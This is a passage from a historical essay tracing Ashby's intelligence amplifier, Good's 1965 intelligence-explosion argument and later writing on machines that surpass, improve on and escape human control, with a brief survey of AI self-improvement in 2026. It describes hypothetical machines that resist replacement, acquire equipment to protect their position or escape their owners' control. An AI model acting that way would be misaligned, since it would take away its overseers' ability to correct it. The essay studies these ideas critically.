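which is about 38% after ten seconds, 61% after eleven and 97% after fifteen. Ashby concluded that a result that is impossible if all its components have to occur simultaneously "may be readily achievable if they can occur in sequence or independently".

The two fast methods need a separate test for each wheel, and a success on one wheel must remain a success regardless of the other wheels. For example, a good combination lock with ten dials opens only when all ten digits are right and gives no sign before then, so a thief may have to try 10¹⁰ combinations. If the lock is worn and each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief needs at most 100 trials.

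Many real problems are somewhere in between. Suppose the 1,000 wheels form 100 groups of ten, and a group succeeds only when all ten of its wheels succeed on the same spin. If each successful group is kept while the others are spun again, it takes about an hour and a half on average for all the wheels to succeed. With 20 groups of fifty, it takes more than 100 million years. So the time depends mainly on the size of the largest part that has to be solved in one piece, and much less on the size of the whole problem.

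Ashby thought that searching was easier because most things on earth are reducible, meaning that they split into parts that do not affect one another. He wrote that this is so common that people take it for granted. If everything affected everything else, turning a page of his book might change the lights, move the table and alter the speed of the clock. His main example was a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values. The inputs have about 10⁷⁰ combinations, but if they go to separate parts, someone can set them one at a time in at most 1,250 trials.

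A person who sets a problem may not know how to divide it into parts that can be solved separately. A government that wants low unemployment and stable prices can't settle one and then turn to the other, because measures that improve one may make the other worse. Ashby wanted to use the amplifier on this kind of problem. He had shown that it could be fast when a problem can be divided, but he had no general method for finding the parts.

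### DAMS

Ashby had already met this difficulty in hardware. In *Design for a Brain* he described a conflict between complexity and speed. A system whose parts are all connected to each other can represent a complicated organism but needs almost unlimited time to adapt, whereas the same parts working independently adapt quickly but can't represent anything complicated. Ashby thought a partly connected system might have some of the advantages of both, and he designed his next machine, DAMS, to test this.

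DAMS stands for Dispersive and Multi-stable System. "Multi-stable" means that the machine is made of many small ultrastable systems, each of which can change its own settings, as the homeostat did. "Dispersive" means that different disturbances set different parts in motion. While one group of parts adapts, the others should stay as they are and keep what they have already learned, like the wheels that have stopped. Ashby wanted the parts connected largely at random, because he thought the brain's were too, and because a designer who specified every connection would be doing work that the machine was supposed to do.

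DAMS could not yet fully demonstrate the theory when members of the Ratio Club saw it in May 1955, and it never did. Ashby noted in his journal that a system that accumulates adaptations must direct disruptive feedback fairly accurately to the parts that need to change. In a random network, this is as hard as finding which move lost a game of chess. The problem does not arise with the wheels because each wheel has its own test.

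Ashby then planned a second version. The Estate of W. Ross Ashby's *DAMS Mark II (Dispersive and Multistable System)* reproduces his index cards for it, which read like a mixture of principles and worries. He wrote on one card, "My artificial brain must concentrate on selection", and on another that relays can do everything. On a third, he suggested inventing a game for the machine, to "let it show what it is good at". The last card reads, "Why not a new model for demonstration?"

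The card about the game shows Ashby looking for a problem to suit his machine, whereas the amplifier's user was supposed to bring a problem and have the machine find the answer. The failure of DAMS does not refute the theory, since Ashby was building it at a small private hospital with few resources, and a larger machine might have done better. But it leaves the homeostat as the amplifier's only working example, and the homeostat's user could always have set the switches by hand.

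### Is intelligence only selection?

Nearly any achievement can be described as a selection, so Ashby's definition is hard to refute but less informative than it looks. A novelist, for example, selects one string of letters from all the strings of that length, but this doesn't explain how anyone writes a good novel or why some novelists are better than others.

The measure in bits has a related weakness, since it doesn't count the work of searching. In the factor problem, the machine's answer contained about 12 bits. But the user had to supply the number 8,633, which contained about 13 bits if it could have been any four-digit number, so the user put in more bits than the machine gave back. The answer was still useful because the machine did the search, and the user couldn't get from the product to its factors without it. Ashby may have been close to seeing this when he wrote in his journal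 that briefing a deputy calls for the same capacity as doing the job oneself.

Ashby's definition also starts with a set of possibilities and a test for choosing among them, and finding these often takes intelligence. For example, someone had to suspect the water before anyone could look for the cause of cholera among the things people drink. Ashby could reply that choosing a question is another selection, from the set of possible questions, but the machine would then need a test for good questions, and he did not offer one.

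Ashby was more persuasive about the importance of judging answers. A recent essay, *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, argues that his main insight was that the key feature of intelligence is discrimination, "being able to spot good from bad", and that the AI industry is quickly rediscovering this. With a good enough test, any outside source of variety can supply possible solutions. On this reading, people can build a machine that solves problems they could not solve, as long as they can recognise a solution.

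That condition excludes many problems. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, but a plan for reducing crime over twenty years is much harder to check. The only complete test is to carry it out and wait, so the machine could fully test only one plan in those twenty years.

Ashby accepted in 1961 that neither people nor computers can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. Bigelow and Hick had raised this objection to his chess player, and it also applies to the amplifier.

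### Who states the goal?

The economic planning machine in Ashby's 1948 article worked to maintain itself, because its feedback measured its own condition. The amplifier's user sets its goal, and it stops when the user's test is satisfied. This largely removes the selfishness that had worried Ashby, but the result then depends on how good the test is.

A badly stated goal can have a solution that nobody wanted. If the random source in the factor problem could also draw one-digit and four-digit numbers, the machine might stop at 1 × 8,633, which passes the test but is useless. More seriously, if a city asked for a plan under which residents report fewer than ten burglaries a month, closing every police station might meet that goal.

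A human adviser would probably understand what the city meant, but a random source would not. Ashby valued random sources for this lack of understanding, because it lets them produce ideas that a person's habits would exclude. It also lets them produce bad ideas that no person would think of excluding. Suppose that in every billion plans, one is good and passes the test, and a thousand are bad but also pass. The machine stops at the first plan that passes, so the chance that it has found the good one is 1 in 1,001, however fast it runs.

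Ashby noticed part of this difficulty. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* he pointed out that good individual results do not automatically make a good overall result, which someone has to define separately. A person with three lottery tickets is happy if just one wins, but a person facing three murder trials is not happy to be acquitted in just one. Ashby used the point to explain how to judge a regulator over a long period, but he did not apply it to the amplifier a few pages later.

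### A bulldozer or a replacement?

TIME wrote that Ashby's machine would amplify intelligence as a bulldozer's engine amplifies the muscle power of the man who controls it. The comparison is close to Ashby's own comparison with a crane, and it is reassuring because the driver decides where the blade goes and can see what it is doing. The user of an intelligence amplifier decides only what counts as a solution, and then has nothing to do until the answer arrives.

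The better users can examine an intelligence amplifier's results, the more it enlarges their power rather than replacing their judgment. Someone who asks for the factors of a number keeps full control, because checking them takes a minute and a wrong answer does no harm. With an economic plan, the user has to trust the test used to select it, and the more the plan exceeds what people can understand, the less reliable their own opinion of it becomes.

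Ashby's most ambitious question was whether people could use their present powers to form a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society. A regulator acts continuously instead of just giving answers, so the machine would make the decisions and people would live with them. This resembles the planning machine of 1948, but Ashby now presented it as a hope and mentioned no danger.

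Ashby's texts on the amplifier support the first of the four claims, that a machine can beat its designer at a task, as long as someone can test the results and the search is short enough. They raise the second claim, that a machine can surpass humans in general, but don't establish it. Ashby inferred from his definition that intellectual power can be amplified just as physical power can, and his journal has an entry on a "Million I.Q. engine". But the inference depends on the definition being a good one, and he had no machine that surpassed people at anything difficult.

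Ashby came closer than before to the third claim, that machines can design better machines. He held that one machine designs another whenever it determines which of several possible forms the other takes. This is a very weak sense of "design", since a machine that turns a switch on a radio set would count as designing the radio. He saw no reason why a chain of regulators should stop at two, but he did not argue that each machine in a chain would be better than the last. On the fourth claim, nothing in the closing chapter suggests that the amplifier might escape human control.

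### The later meaning of the phrase

"Intelligence amplification" now usually means something more modest, the use of computers to help people think. The American engineer Douglas Engelbart took up the phrase in 1962 for a research programme on augmenting human intellect, in which people would work on problems using a computer and its screen. The person stays involved throughout. An architect, for example, might move a wall on the screen, see how the light in the room changes and move the wall back.

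This kind of help needs much richer communication than Ashby's machine did. The essay *human enhancement beyond the machine age* argues that intellectual power alone is not enough to enhance human beings. People and machines would also need many channels of input and output, and languages to go with them, because thinking cannot be separated from the living animal and its surroundings. The essay is about people sharing intelligence functions with the environment they have made, and it predicts that they will take a long time to get used to this.

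In Ashby's design, the person states the goal once and the machine does nearly all the selecting. With an assistive tool, the person selects at every step and can change the goal along the way, which gives some protection against stating it badly. An architect who asks for more light, for example, may find that the room is now too hot and revise the request. But the person's speed and judgment limit what person and tool can do together, and Ashby had wanted to remove that limit.

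## From Teddington to Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1958 to 1965

Good argued that each machine in a chain could design a better one, a step Ashby had not taken. His 1965 paper is the best-known version of the argument. By then, much of the research on thinking machines had moved to America. The shift was already visible in November 1958, when members of the Ratio Club appeared on the same programme at Teddington, near London, as the Americans who were founding artificial intelligence.

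### The Teddington symposium

The National Physical Laboratory held its symposium on the "Mechanisation of Thought Processes" at Teddington from 24 to 27 November. TIME's *Machines with Experience* described its purpose as lifting computers "above the rank of half-witted prodigies". In an *Opening Address* to a later conference there, the laboratory's director, Sutherland (1961), said that over 80% of the laboratory's effort went into applying physics to industry, and that it held at least two such symposia a year for this purpose.

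Uttley, who had moved to the laboratory from Malvern, edited the proceedings with D. V. Blake and gave a paper on computing conditional probabilities. His machines learned by counting how often one event followed another. If a machine has detected 50 flashes of light and a bang has followed 45 of them, it estimates the probability of a bang after a flash as 45/50 = 0.9. If its threshold is 0.8, it reacts to the next flash as if the bang had already come.

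The first volume of the National Physical Laboratory's proceedings (1959) contains papers by Uttley, MacKay and Ashby alongside two by the Americans Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. Ashby stayed away from the club's reunion the same week but contributed a paper on habituation, the way an animal stops responding to a repeated harmless stimulus. The second volume contains papers by McCulloch and by Barlow, who presented his theory that the senses reduce redundancy.

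McCarthy proposed a program that would deduce what to do from facts stored in a logical language. People could then improve the program by telling it things instead of rewriting it. In his example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport, and the program works out that he should first walk to his car. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked the proposal in the *Discussion of the Paper*. He asked how a machine with millions of stored facts would find the few it needed. He also pointed out that taking a taxi might be cheaper, and that the example ignored what time the man had to be at the airport.

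Bar-Hillel came closest to discussing whether machines could surpass people when he said that many humans cannot always pick out the relevant premises for an argument. He did not see "the slightest reason" to believe that the machines of the day could do things that people find difficult. This was already false as a general rule, since computers did long calculations that people found difficult. It was a stronger objection to McCarthy's program, because nobody had shown how a machine could identify the relevant facts.

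McCarthy replied that he had chosen a simple example to show the kinds of reasoning involved. He thought it already raised the conceptual difficulties, and that complexity would be easy to add once they were solved. Bar-Hillel thought the gap was many orders of magnitude. They were arguing about whether a machine could match human common sense, and neither considered what would happen if one surpassed it.

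Learning machines caused a separate argument. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey commented on A. M. Andrew's paper "Learning Machines" at the meeting and then in the press. His notes on the paper are among his papers at the Bodleian Libraries, in the file *Symposium on the Mechanization of Thought Processes, 1958-1959*.

Bar-Hillel opened his attack by saying that McCarthy's paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which Good had recently proposed. Good later helped edit *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of what he called partly baked ideas, and wrote an essay for it on the social implications of artificial intelligence.

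### Who went to America, and who paid

Five of the club's 21 members later made careers in the United States, according to Husbands and Holland. Gold became a professor of astronomy, Shipton worked on biomedical technology and McLardy developed psychiatric communities, so only Ashby and Good brought an interest in intelligent machines with them.

The University of Illinois offered Ashby a post in 1960 at the instigation of the physicist Heinz von Foerster, according to the University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby*. Ashby worked there in biophysics and electrical engineering until he retired in 1970. Von Foerster, who had edited the transcripts of the Macy conferences, ran the university's Biological Computer Laboratory. The university employed Ashby, but the laboratory's research depended heavily on grants from the US Navy and Air Force. Stuart Umpleby, who studied there, describes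 in *Heinz von Foerster and the Mansfield Amendment* (2003) how the laboratory declined after Congress restricted military funding for research with no military purpose.

This was a large change from Barnwood House, but Ashby had developed his main ideas before he received American money. Before he moved, he had published the warning about the planning machine, the argument about chess, the law of requisite variety and the intelligence amplifier.

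Good's paper also had mixed origins. He worked for British intelligence for most of the 1950s, and IBM's research centre in New York State issued two of his reports on related subjects in 1958 and 1959. He based the 1965 paper on a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1962 and another to an American engineering institute in January 1963. He thanked a typist at his employer at the time, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that did research for the American government. By the time the paper appeared he was back in England, at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory.

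### Good's earlier versions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good cites three of his earlier pieces for the idea of an intelligence explosion. The oldest is a 1951 review of a book by Hartree, the physicist who agreed with Lovelace about the limits of computers. The other two are a 1959 IBM report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, and his essay in *The Scientist Speculates*.

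The 1959 report, named partly after the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's learning networks, already contains most of the argument. Good supposed that people could have a capable enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought this could lead to either a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

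Good also thought the change might be sudden, because a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to a critical size. There might then be very little time between having no good machines and having many excellent ones. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

### The argument of 1965

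Good opened the 1965 paper by declaring that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He defined such a machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", even the cleverest. His argument then takes a few lines:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
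3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's is the clearest statement of the third claim by any member of the club. Turing had expected machines to sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and Ashby's planning machine had ordered more parts for itself. In Good's version, the machine uses its skill as a designer to design the next machine, which is positive feedback in the engineers' sense.

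Good also had to explain why anyone would build such a machine. B. V. Bowden, who had edited a popular book on computers, said on British television in August 1962 that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless because there was an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that it would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could get ultraintelligence for twice the price. He gave no reason for this figure, and elsewhere in the paper he noted that a whale has about three times as many nerve cells as a person. He added that some whales might be ultraintelligent, but a simpler conclusion is that doubling the size of a brain is not enough to make it ultraintelligent.

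Good also considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could gradually improve itself, by acquiring new equipment, until it was unrecognisable. The machine would then keep its job, but its owners would have a new worry, because a machine that protects its position and acquires equipment resembles the one Ashby had warned about in 1948.

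Good's condition that the machine be docile received much less attention. He expected the machine to explain how to control it, so it would have to be willing to help before people knew how to make it help. This is possible if the first machine is only a little cleverer than its makers and they have trained it well. But they would also need a way to check its advice, and Good did not suggest one.

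The condition must hold for every later machine too. If each machine passed on its docility to its successor with a probability of 99%, the chance that all of fifty successors were docile would be

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

A docile machine might get better at making docile successors. Good's argument depends on each machine being better at design than the one before, and this skill might include designing safe machines.

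### What the machine would be worth

The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that his fellow economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He admitted that "the sign is uncertain", since humanity might instead become redundant.

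He doubted that anyone would provide more than about a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, without seeing the machine first. If the machine really were worth £10¹⁷, even one chance in a billion of success would justify that sum:

£10¹⁷ × 10⁻⁹ = £100 million

Whether a successful machine would bring a gain or a loss matters much more than its price. Suppose the gain and the loss would each be one megakeynes. If the loss is more likely, the machine is a bad bet at any price. Good assumed in his opening sentence that the gain was more likely, and he offered little support for this beyond his hope that the machines might solve the problems that "microbes and men" had created.

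### How Good thought it would work

Good's discussion of the intelligence explosion takes up about a page. Most of the paper is about how to build the first ultraintelligent machine, which he expected to consist largely of an artificial neural network.

Good put the number of nerve cells in the human cortex at about five billion, all working at once. He expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than nerve cells do, but if each cell counts as one processor, a computer that does one thing at a time is still behind by a factor of 5,000. He concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working together. He suggested giving the units tiny radio transmitters and receivers, so that two neighbouring units would be connected when they were tuned to about the same frequency, and better tuning would strengthen the connection. He allowed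 that reliable electronic parts might make all this unnecessary, since the brain has to use many extra cells to make up for the ones that fail.

The network would learn through small random changes. A connection would have a small chance of gaining one step in strength each time it helped fire a unit, and a small chance of losing one step if it stayed idle for long enough. If the chance were 1 in 100, a connection would need about 100 successful uses to gain a step. Good wanted the changes to be rare because otherwise the machine would change too quickly to be useful. A teacher would also reward and punish the machine, as one teaches a child, and Good thought that giving it some of a robot's powers would make this easier.

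Good based his theory of memory on the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb's idea of the cell assembly, a group of nerve cells that excite one another and so tend to become active together. Good added smaller groups, or subassemblies, which several assemblies can share. When enough of an assembly's subassemblies become active, the whole assembly fires, and the person remembers.

He treated remembering as a problem in probability, like finding a document in a library from index terms. For a memory D and a clue W, his rule is

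log P(D | W) = log P(D) + I(D : W)

where P(D | W) is the probability that D is the right memory given the clue, and I(D : W) is the information that the clue provides about it. For example, someone trying to remember which of 1,024 acquaintances sent a letter starts with a probability of 1/1,024 for each. If the writer plays the cello and 32 of the acquaintances do, the probability for each cellist rises to 1/32, so the clue provides five bits. A second clue, that the writer has a beard, provides another five bits if only one of the 32 cellists has one. If 16 of them do, it provides only one bit.

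A system that recalls well must take account of how clues overlap. Good called these overlaps interactions and supposed that shared subassemblies represent them in the brain. He guessed that only a machine with millions of parallel units could compete with the brain at handling these overlaps. He also suggested that sleep lets the brain replay the most interesting events of the day, so that half-formed subassemblies can settle without interference.

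Good thought that a baby's ability to become familiar with objects and sounds was more remarkable than anything it learned later. He inferred that building a machine as intelligent as an ape would be most of the work. This helps explain why he expected an explosion soon after machines reached the human level.

Good's paper contained "no blueprint" for the machine, and he wrote that it would not reach the drawing board until many people had "talked big" and others had built small. Until then, he expected the best results from people and machines working closely together, for example at chess, where the machine calculates and the person supplies imagination. He hoped that the successes of these partnerships by about 1980 would attract large grants.

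### Did Turing, Ashby or the club influence him?

The reference list of Good's paper includes six other members of the Ratio Club: Ashby, Walter, Uttley, MacKay, Woodward and Sholl. Good used their work on brains and information. For instance, he took figures for the cortex from Sholl's book and cited MacKay on the levels of mental processes. He cited only himself for the intelligence explosion. Turing is not in the list, although Good's plan to teach a machine like a child by reward and punishment closely resembles Turing's in *Mind*.

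Going by the dates, Turing could have influenced Good through the club. Good heard Turing's talk on educating a computer in December 1950, and the earliest piece he later cited for the intelligence explosion appeared in 1951. At the time of the talk, Turing had also just published his remark that machines might help to make up their own programs.

But Good had been discussing computers with people close to Turing years before he joined. He cites a private communication from 1946 in which Newman, his former superior at Bletchley Park, suggested that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper". Good had also worked under Turing there, and later recalled talking with him about programming machines to play chess. If Turing gave Good the idea that machines would outstrip people, he most likely did so at Bletchley Park.

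No surviving evidence shows that Turing or Ashby gave Good the idea that better machines would be better designers. Good could easily have read Ashby's chapter on the intelligence amplifier, which appeared in the same 1956 volume as the MacKay chapter he cites, but the book he lists under Ashby's name is *Design for a Brain*.

### From survival to extinction

Good later came to suspect that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He wrote this in 1998, at the age of 81, in a third-person biographical statement connected with an award from the IEEE Computer Society. He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. James Barrat published part of the statement in his book *Our Final Invention* (2013), and Gizmodo printed a long excerpt from the book about Good.

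Good had lost confidence that people would control an intelligence explosion, for much the same reason as the scholar in Butler's *Erewhon*, though he had not found a flaw in the idea itself. The brief statement gives no detailed argument. He had considered the possibility before, writing about extermination in 1959 and about an uncertain sign in 1965.

### Must each improvement make the next one easier?

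Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong. The philosopher David Chalmers's paper *The Singularity* traces the basic argument to Good and states the assumption it needs, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. That assumption could fail even if every machine designed one better than itself.

Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on some scale and designs a successor with 110. What happens next depends on how the later gains compare with that first gain of 10:

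| Each gain, compared with the one before | Ability after 10 successors | Ability after 50 successors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as large | 360 | About 455,000 |
| The same size | 200 | 600 |
| Half as large | Just under 120 | Just under 120 |

In the last row, each machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 120. This could happen if the easy improvements came first, as they often do in engineering.

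An explosion could happen even without growing gains if each machine worked faster than the last. If the first successor took a year to design and each later one took half as long as the one before, the whole series would be finished within two years. Even with gains of a constant size, ability would pass any given level in that time. But if each gain were half the previous one, ability would stay below 120 however quickly the machines worked.

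Some steps in building a better machine are hard to speed up by thinking. A better chip needs a factory, and a new training method needs experiments that may occupy many computers for weeks. Good's conclusion also doesn't fully follow from his definition, which compared the machine with any one person. Large teams design computers, and a machine could be cleverer than every member of a team without being able to replace the team. Copying the machine would help, if there were enough computers to run the copies.

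### Self-improvement in late 2026

AI systems now help build their successors, so the weak form of the third claim is true. Evidence on whether this speeds up progress is mixed, even within one company. "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind found its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and organisational investment.

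A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains, according to "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (The News International, November 2026). Both statements can be true, because AI might do a large share of the work while the remaining problems become harder, leaving the overall rate unchanged. The October finding is better evidence about speed because it rests on measurements, but it could miss a change that had only just begun.

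In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI tested the inventive part of the work more directly by asking two models to find a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether they could have invented it.

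Other evidence points towards faster progress. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (METR, an evaluator, November 2026) found that the length of task that models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. This growth is very fast, but its cause is unclear because companies have also been spending more on computers and staff. "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (AI Futures Project, November 2026) estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Largely for this reason, the project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development by a substantial amount.

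The supply of computers may limit how much such researchers could achieve. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. This supports Good's argument, because a clever machine could take over the work of finding better algorithms. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a machine that devised many new algorithms would still have to wait for a computer to test them.

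## Who said it first, and what later writers inherited

Modern discussions of self-improving machines usually start with Good's 1965 paper, but parts of his argument had circulated in Britain and elsewhere since the late 1940s. Deciding who was first requires comparing Turing and Ashby with the Americans who were writing about computers in the same years.

### American contemporaries

Berkeley (1949), a consultant in New York, wrote one of the first popular books on computers, *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*. He argued that a machine thinks if it can calculate, choose and remember. A walker who reads a signpost and turns left is thinking, and a computer does something similar when it checks whether a number is bigger than 3 and uses the result to pick its next step. Berkeley wrote that the new machines could solve problems that a human life is too short for, which is roughly the narrow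 form of the first claim that Lovelace had made. He devoted his last chapter to how society might control such machines, and quoted *Frankenstein* and Čapek's play when discussing the future.

The fears reached a much larger audience on 18 February 1950, when *The Saturday Evening Post*, a weekly magazine with millions of readers, published *You're Not Very Smart After All*. The reporter, John Kobler, described how a computer at Harvard worked out the most economical speeds for a new bomber. A mathematician needed two days to prepare the problem, and the machine produced 7,920 results in 36 hours. Kobler was certain that computers could calculate better than any human being.

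Howard Aiken, who ran the Harvard laboratory, told Kobler that computers "can't think any more than a stone" and that nothing would ever replace the mathematician. But he also said that the ultimate goal of computers was "to design other machines". He therefore rejected the second claim, that machines can surpass humans in general, but accepted a version of the third, that they can improve themselves or design better machines. He did not say whether the new machines would be better than the old ones, or how much of the designing people would still do.

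Wiener was the pessimist in Kobler's article. He thought computers might manage a national economy wisely, but greedy individuals or a totalitarian government could use them to rig markets and restrict freedom. He also expected machines to do to routine mental work what the steam shovel had done to digging, leaving the average person with "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". Kobler reported that the people who built the machines did not share these fears and expected hundreds of thousands of new jobs.

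Wiener took the warning about jobs outside science in 1949, when he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the American car workers' union. He said more about political control in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), where he answered Dominique Dubarle, a French friar who had reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948 and imagined a machine for governing whole countries. Wiener replied that he feared a few people would use such a machine to control everyone else, not that it would take control on its own.

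Ashby published his story of a machine that plans the economy in the same month as Dubarle's review, which describes a similar machine. Ashby's machine gradually escapes its owners' control, while Wiener worried about what the owners would do with such a machine.

Wiener later moved closer to Ashby's position. In a 1960 *Science* article, he argued that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations and may be dangerous as a result. They might act too fast for people to intervene, so people had to be sure that the machine's purpose was the one they really wanted. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1963), he restated the first claim, that a machine can beat its designer at a task, as a religious puzzle. He asked how God could play a real game against the Devil, whom he had made. If the contest in the Book of Job is genuine, a creator can lose to his own creature. Wiener regarded the inventor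 of a game-playing machine as a creator with limited powers, and used Samuel's draughts program as his example.

The most important American statement about machines that build machines came earlier, from the Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann. In September 1948 he spoke to a symposium of brain scientists at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena. A machine tool makes things simpler than itself, so one might expect complexity to fall whenever one machine builds another. Von Neumann argued that this need not happen above a certain minimum level. He imagined a machine with three parts:

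1. A constructor builds whatever a set of instructions describes.
2. A copier duplicates the instructions.
3. A controller starts the other two and puts the copied instructions into the new machine.

If the instructions describe these three parts, the machine builds another like itself, which can do the same. If the description also includes a fourth device, the machine builds that too. A change in the instructions can pass to every later generation, like a mutation.

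Von Neumann concluded that machines could build others more complicated than themselves. This removes one objection to the third claim, but a more complicated machine is not necessarily more intelligent. He did not explain how a machine would find a better design.

### Who was first?

The table lists the main statements of the four claims: that a machine can (1) beat its designer at a task, (2) surpass humans in general, (3) improve itself or design better machines, and (4) escape human control. The last column gives the speaker's employer or the main source of money.

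| Date | Who | Claims | Where, and to whom | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | Lovelace | 1, for calculation | Notes for scientific readers | Private means |
| 1863 | Butler | 2 and 4; wavers on 3 | Letter to a New Zealand newspaper | His sheep farm |
| 1921 | Čapek | 4 | Play for a Prague audience | The theatre |
| Feb 1947 | Turing | 3, in a weak form | Lecture to mathematicians in London | British state |
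| 1948 | Turing | 2, as a possibility | Laboratory report with few readers | British state |
| Sept 1948 | Von Neumann | 3, for complexity | Talk to brain scientists in Pasadena | Private institute and fund |
| Dec 1948 | Ashby | 1, 2 and 4; close to 3 | British trade journal for engineers | Private hospital |
| 1949 | Berkeley | 1, for calculation | Popular American book | His own consultancy |
| Feb 1950 | Shannon | 1, for chess | *Scientific American* | Bell Telephone Laboratories |
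| Feb 1950 | Aiken | 3, as a goal | The Saturday Evening Post | Harvard, IBM and the US Navy |
| 1951 | Turing | 2 and 4; 3 in a weak form | Lecture in Manchester | University post |
| 1959 | Good | 2 and 3; 4 as a possibility | Research report | IBM |
| 1960 | Wiener | 1 and 4 | *Science* | American university |
| 1965 | Good | 2 and 3; 4 unless the machine is docile | Yearbook for computer specialists | American defence research institute |

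Ashby has the best case for priority on the first and fourth claims, excluding fiction, satire and plain calculation. He published fourteen months before Shannon wrote that a chess program might beat its designer. He also gave a reason why a machine might acquire better judgement than its builder. He wrote about loss of control twelve years before Wiener's article in *Science*.

The second claim also originated in Britain, with both Ashby and Turing. Turing raised the possibility in his 1948 report, which hardly anyone saw, and Ashby was the first to publish it. Neither seems to have got the idea from the other, since their surviving letters are about modelling the brain.

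The British were not clearly the first to make the third claim. Turing suggested in 1947 that a program might improve its own instructions, but von Neumann gave the first general argument about machines building more complicated machines. The idea appeared even earlier in American science fiction, for example in John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932). Good's contribution was to combine the second and third claims.

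These dates also complicate any simple contrast between Britain and California. Two of the main early statements about machines that build better machines had Californian audiences. Von Neumann spoke in Pasadena in 1948, and Good tried out his argument in Los Angeles in 1962, though neither man lived in California and Silicon Valley did not yet have its name.

### From Good to Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

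Ashby gained little influence from stating the idea first. Good had far more, partly because later writers quoted him. He advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name credits "Minsky and Good" with showing how neural networks could grow by themselves.

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced Good's argument to a new generation in "The Coming Technological Singularity", a talk he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in Ohio in 1993. He quoted Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine and the condition that it be docile. He thought Good had described the runaway process correctly but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In Vinge's view, such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

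Eliezer Yudkowsky came to the subject as a teenager in the 1990s through Vinge's writing. He later co-founded an institute that first aimed to speed up superhuman AI and then turned to studying its risks. His paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) took its name and starting point from Good. In it he asked whether returns on investment in intelligence would grow or shrink, a question Good had not examined when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted Good's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) and suggested that Good might have been the first to set out its essentials. He also discussed Turing's child machine.

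Turing's predictions of a takeover took longer to become widely known. His mother printed the "heretical theory" lecture in her 1959 biography of him, but it was hard to find until it appeared in much later collections. Stuart Russell, a British-born computer scientist at Berkeley, has since made Turing's 1951 warnings well known. He used them in *Human Compatible* (2019) and in the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, seventy years after Turing's broadcast. Russell also quotes Wiener's 1960 warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine.

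Ashby seldom appears in this line of writing. Vinge's talk has a section on intelligence amplification, by which he meant people becoming more intelligent by using computers and networks, but he did not mention Ashby's use of the phrase. The standard textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig does describe Ashby and the Ratio Club, but as pioneers of control theory. The 2026 papers that apply the law of requisite variety to AI use his 1956 book, not his 1948 story about losing control.

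One likely reason is that AI and cybernetics became separate fields of research. The Royal Signals Institution's *Turing, Cybernetics and the Forgotten Histories of AI* summarises a lecture in which Williams dated the split to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy and his colleagues there favoured machines that followed logical rules, and Williams argued that adaptive, cybernetic machines then fell out of favour. People who trained in AI over the following decades had little reason to read about homeostats. Ashby had also published his warning in an engineering magazine, whereas Good's paper appeared in a yearbook for computer specialists and contained a short, easily quoted passage.

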